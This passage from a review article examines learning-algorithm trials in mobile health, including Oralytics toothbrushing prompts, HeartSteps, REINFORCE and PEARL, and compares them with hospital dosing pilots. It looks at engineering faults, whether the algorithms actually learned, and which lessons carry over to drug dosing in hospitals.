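Red and yellow faults triggered an immediate email to the engineers, who could take longer to deal with the yellow ones. By spring 2024, the algorithm had caused no red faults.

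One yellow fault appeared only as the trial grew, so a test with ten people could easily have missed it. The algorithm requested data from another part of the system, which limited requests per minute. As more people joined, the algorithm exceeded the limit and received empty replies. The engineers fixed this by making the requests more efficient.

In another case, clinical staff noticed that only a small fraction of participants had any prompts scheduled. The algorithm had worked correctly, but the software that collected its schedules had timed out before they arrived and sent blank ones to some phones. Engineers fixed the fault on the next business day. The team graded it green, but on a ward a blank schedule could mean a missed dose, so the same fault would have to be graded red.

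The whole algorithm service also went down twice, for two days each time, affecting 23 people in November and 24 in January. Their phones kept using the old schedules. The researchers list seven problems that triggered a fallback during the main trial. They also lost seven participants' data because an engineering fault saved it incorrectly.

Some data never reached the database. Ghosh and colleagues report that the toothbrush had no memory of its own, so its data could be lost permanently when it couldn't connect. The researchers couldn't change this because they had bought a commercial toothbrush.

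### Did Oralytics learn?

An algorithm that makes random choices can appear to have learned something when its results are due to chance. To check for this, Trella and colleagues examined 16 situations, such as a morning after a week of poor brushing. For each one, they ran the algorithm 500 times on simulated participants for whom prompts made no difference. If the real estimates looked like the simulated ones, chance could explain them.

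In some situations the algorithm did seem to have learned. It came to favour evening prompts for people who had brushed poorly, had received few prompts and hadn't opened the app the day before. It came to avoid morning prompts for people who were already brushing well, had received more prompts and had opened the app. Its estimate of the benefit of morning prompts also rose for poor brushers who had received more prompts and hadn't opened the app. On its own, that rise would have looked like learning, but the simulations showed that it was probably due to chance.

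This is moderate evidence that the learning procedure worked. The simulated participants came from models fitted to the same trial, so errors in those models could affect the test. The analysis also doesn't show that anyone brushed better because the algorithm learned, since everyone in the main trial had the learning version and no comparison group received prompts at fixed odds.

A more basic problem was that many prompts arrived too late. In a later analysis, *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors*, Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues (2026) looked at 1,808 half-days in which a participant had both received a prompt and brushed. In 47.6% of them, the person had brushed before the prompt arrived. The app had relied on the usual brushing times people gave when they joined, but many brushed at other times.

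Late prompts could also have led the algorithm to underestimate the effect of a well-timed prompt. Suppose a prompt adds 10 seconds of good brushing if it arrives in time and nothing if it arrives too late. If nearly half arrive too late, the average gain is about 5 seconds. None of the three grades of alert would have caught this, because the software was working as designed.

The follow-up trial instead sends each prompt with a fixed probability of 0.5 and learns only what time to send it. Timing is easier to learn because the toothbrush records when a person brushes whether or not a prompt was sent, so the system can predict brushing times without trying out different treatments. It sends prompts earlier when its prediction is less certain.

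Among the first 20 people to finish, the learned times fell within the three hours before brushing 58.8% of the time, compared with 48.8% for the times people had supplied. The real advantage may be smaller, because the app sent its prompts at the learned times and those prompts may have led some people to brush soon afterwards. An analysis of the earlier trial's data suggests that learned times can do worse than supplied times for people with very irregular habits.

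So the algorithm in the follow-up trial still learns during use, but it no longer learns whether a prompt helps. If the trial shows that the app improves brushing, that won't be evidence that the earlier algorithm's choices were good.

### HeartSteps, REINFORCE and PEARL

Three other projects used learning algorithms to encourage healthy behaviour. They differ most in what they can say about whether the learning itself helped.

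HeartSteps is an app that decides five times a day whether to suggest some physical activity. In its first trial, reported by Klasnja and colleagues in 2019, the app sent suggestions with fixed probabilities and did not learn from the results. Among 44 adults, a suggestion initially raised the number of steps in the next half hour by 66%, but the effect faded, and the average over the six weeks was 14%. A learning algorithm in this setting has to adapt as people get used to its messages.

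Later versions of HeartSteps did learn during use, and researchers developed the simulation test for chance patterns to analyse one of them. A gap in the records limited that analysis. When step counts arrived late, the algorithm used estimates. Ghosh and colleagues report that the system never saved these estimates and later overwrote them with the real counts. Researchers therefore could not reconstruct the data behind some of the algorithm's decisions.

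REINFORCE tested text messages that encourage people with diabetes to take their pills. The algorithm used data from electronic pill bottles to learn, during use, which kinds of message worked for each person. Lauffenburger and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 60 people to receive these messages or no messages. Adherence was 13.6 percentage points higher with the messages, but the 95% interval ran from 1.7 to 27.1 points. Because the control group got no messages, the trial can't separate the benefit of the algorithm's learning from the benefit of being reminded.

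The PEARL trial, reported in 2025, randomly assigned 13,463 Fitbit users to receive no messages, random messages, messages chosen by a fixed rule based on a survey, or messages chosen by an algorithm that learned during use. After a month, people in the learning group were taking 296 more steps a day than those who got no messages, 218 more than the random group and 238 more than the fixed-rule group. After two months, they were still taking 210 more steps a day than the group without messages.

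Of the four projects, PEARL therefore gives the clearest evidence that learning can add to the benefit of the messages themselves. The gain was small, about 4% of the 5,600 steps that people took at the start. The main analysis included only 7,711 of the 13,463 people, so the result may not hold for those who dropped out or supplied too little data. A trial with 60 people in each group would have had almost no chance of detecting an effect this small.

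### Locked on the ward, learning on the phone

| Pilot or trial | Where | Did it learn during use? | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-DITR, insulin | Hospital | Almost certainly not | The same patients' first day |
| iNCDSS, insulin | Hospital | Almost certainly not | Senior specialists |
| Propofol | Supervised volunteers | Apparently not | Published results |
| CURATE.AI (early version), transplant drug | Hospital | Yes, about one patient at a time | Four patients dosed as usual |
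| iLet, insulin | Daily life | Yes, about one patient at a time | Usual insulin treatment |
| Oralytics, prompts | Daily life | Yes, from the whole group | No separate group |
| HeartSteps (later versions), suggestions | Daily life | Yes | No separate group in the analysed trial |
| REINFORCE, text messages | Daily life | Yes | No messages |
| PEARL, messages | Daily life | Yes | No messages, random messages and a fixed rule |

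These examples fit the pattern that hospital pilots mostly test locked policies, while live learning mostly happens outside hospitals. They are well-known cases, not a systematic count, so they can't show how strong the pattern is. The review of 50 studies that trained treatment policies on existing data also fits, since only three of those studies went on to test their policies on people.

The pilots cover drugs as well as messages. CURATE.AI and the iLet both learn about drugs, but what they learn from one patient doesn't change how they treat the next. Hospitals have learned across patients in the Michigan ECMO trial and in dose-finding trials, using rules simple enough to work out on paper. The table includes no hospital software that learns from one patient's outcome how to treat another.

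The four conditions for a suitable task explain much of this. With messages, outcomes come quickly, there are few options, and sending nothing is a safe default. A hospital that wants to learn across patients usually has fewer decisions to learn from and faces worse consequences from each mistake, and permission is harder to get.

### What carries over from prompts to drugs

The engineering is the part of these pilots that applies best to hospitals. Like the pilot systems, a dosing system needs stored probabilities, a fallback, graded alerts and someone who looks at the dashboard. It can also have the same faults. The request limit in Oralytics caused trouble only when more people joined, so a hospital should test its software with as many simultaneous users as it expects in the full trial. It should also keep the exact data behind each decision. If a late kidney result replaces the old one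 in the database, later analysts won't know why the patient got dose A.

Some safeguards would need to change in a hospital. A ward shouldn't choose treatments by coin toss when its algorithm fails, as Oralytics did with messages, and a schedule prepared weeks ahead would be dangerous for a patient whose kidneys might fail tomorrow. Limits on the odds of choosing each treatment would also cause extra treatment failures, rather than a few wasted messages.

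The message trials' evidence about benefit barely applies to drug choice. An algorithm that can learn when to send a message may not be able to learn which drug to give, because the outcomes, the size of the effects and the unrecorded influences are all different. The message trials also have no doctor between the algorithm and the person, so they can't show how a learning system would perform when doctors override it.

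The insulin pilots show how doctors respond to software that suggests drug doses, but the software didn't change as it was used. Doctors who adopted 90% or more of the advice from that fixed software might be less willing to follow a system that sometimes recommends the less promising dose in order to learn.

Insulin dosing for hospital patients looks like a good place to combine the two. A first version could choose between the doctor's planned dose and a slightly lower one, update once a week, and return to the doctor's dose whenever something failed. Glucose readings would arrive within hours. But insulin given at breakfast can still affect the reading before lunch, so the designers would have to decide which dose to attribute each result to.

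Such a pilot would still learn slowly. In Ying's trial, the software made 760 recommendations for 75 patients over about 11 months of recruitment, or roughly 16 a week. Oralytics made 336 decisions a week with 24 people using the app. A ward that updated its software weekly, as Oralytics did, would have about one twentieth as much new data for each update. That should be enough to show whether the learning loop works safely with doctors involved, but probably not whether it finds better doses.
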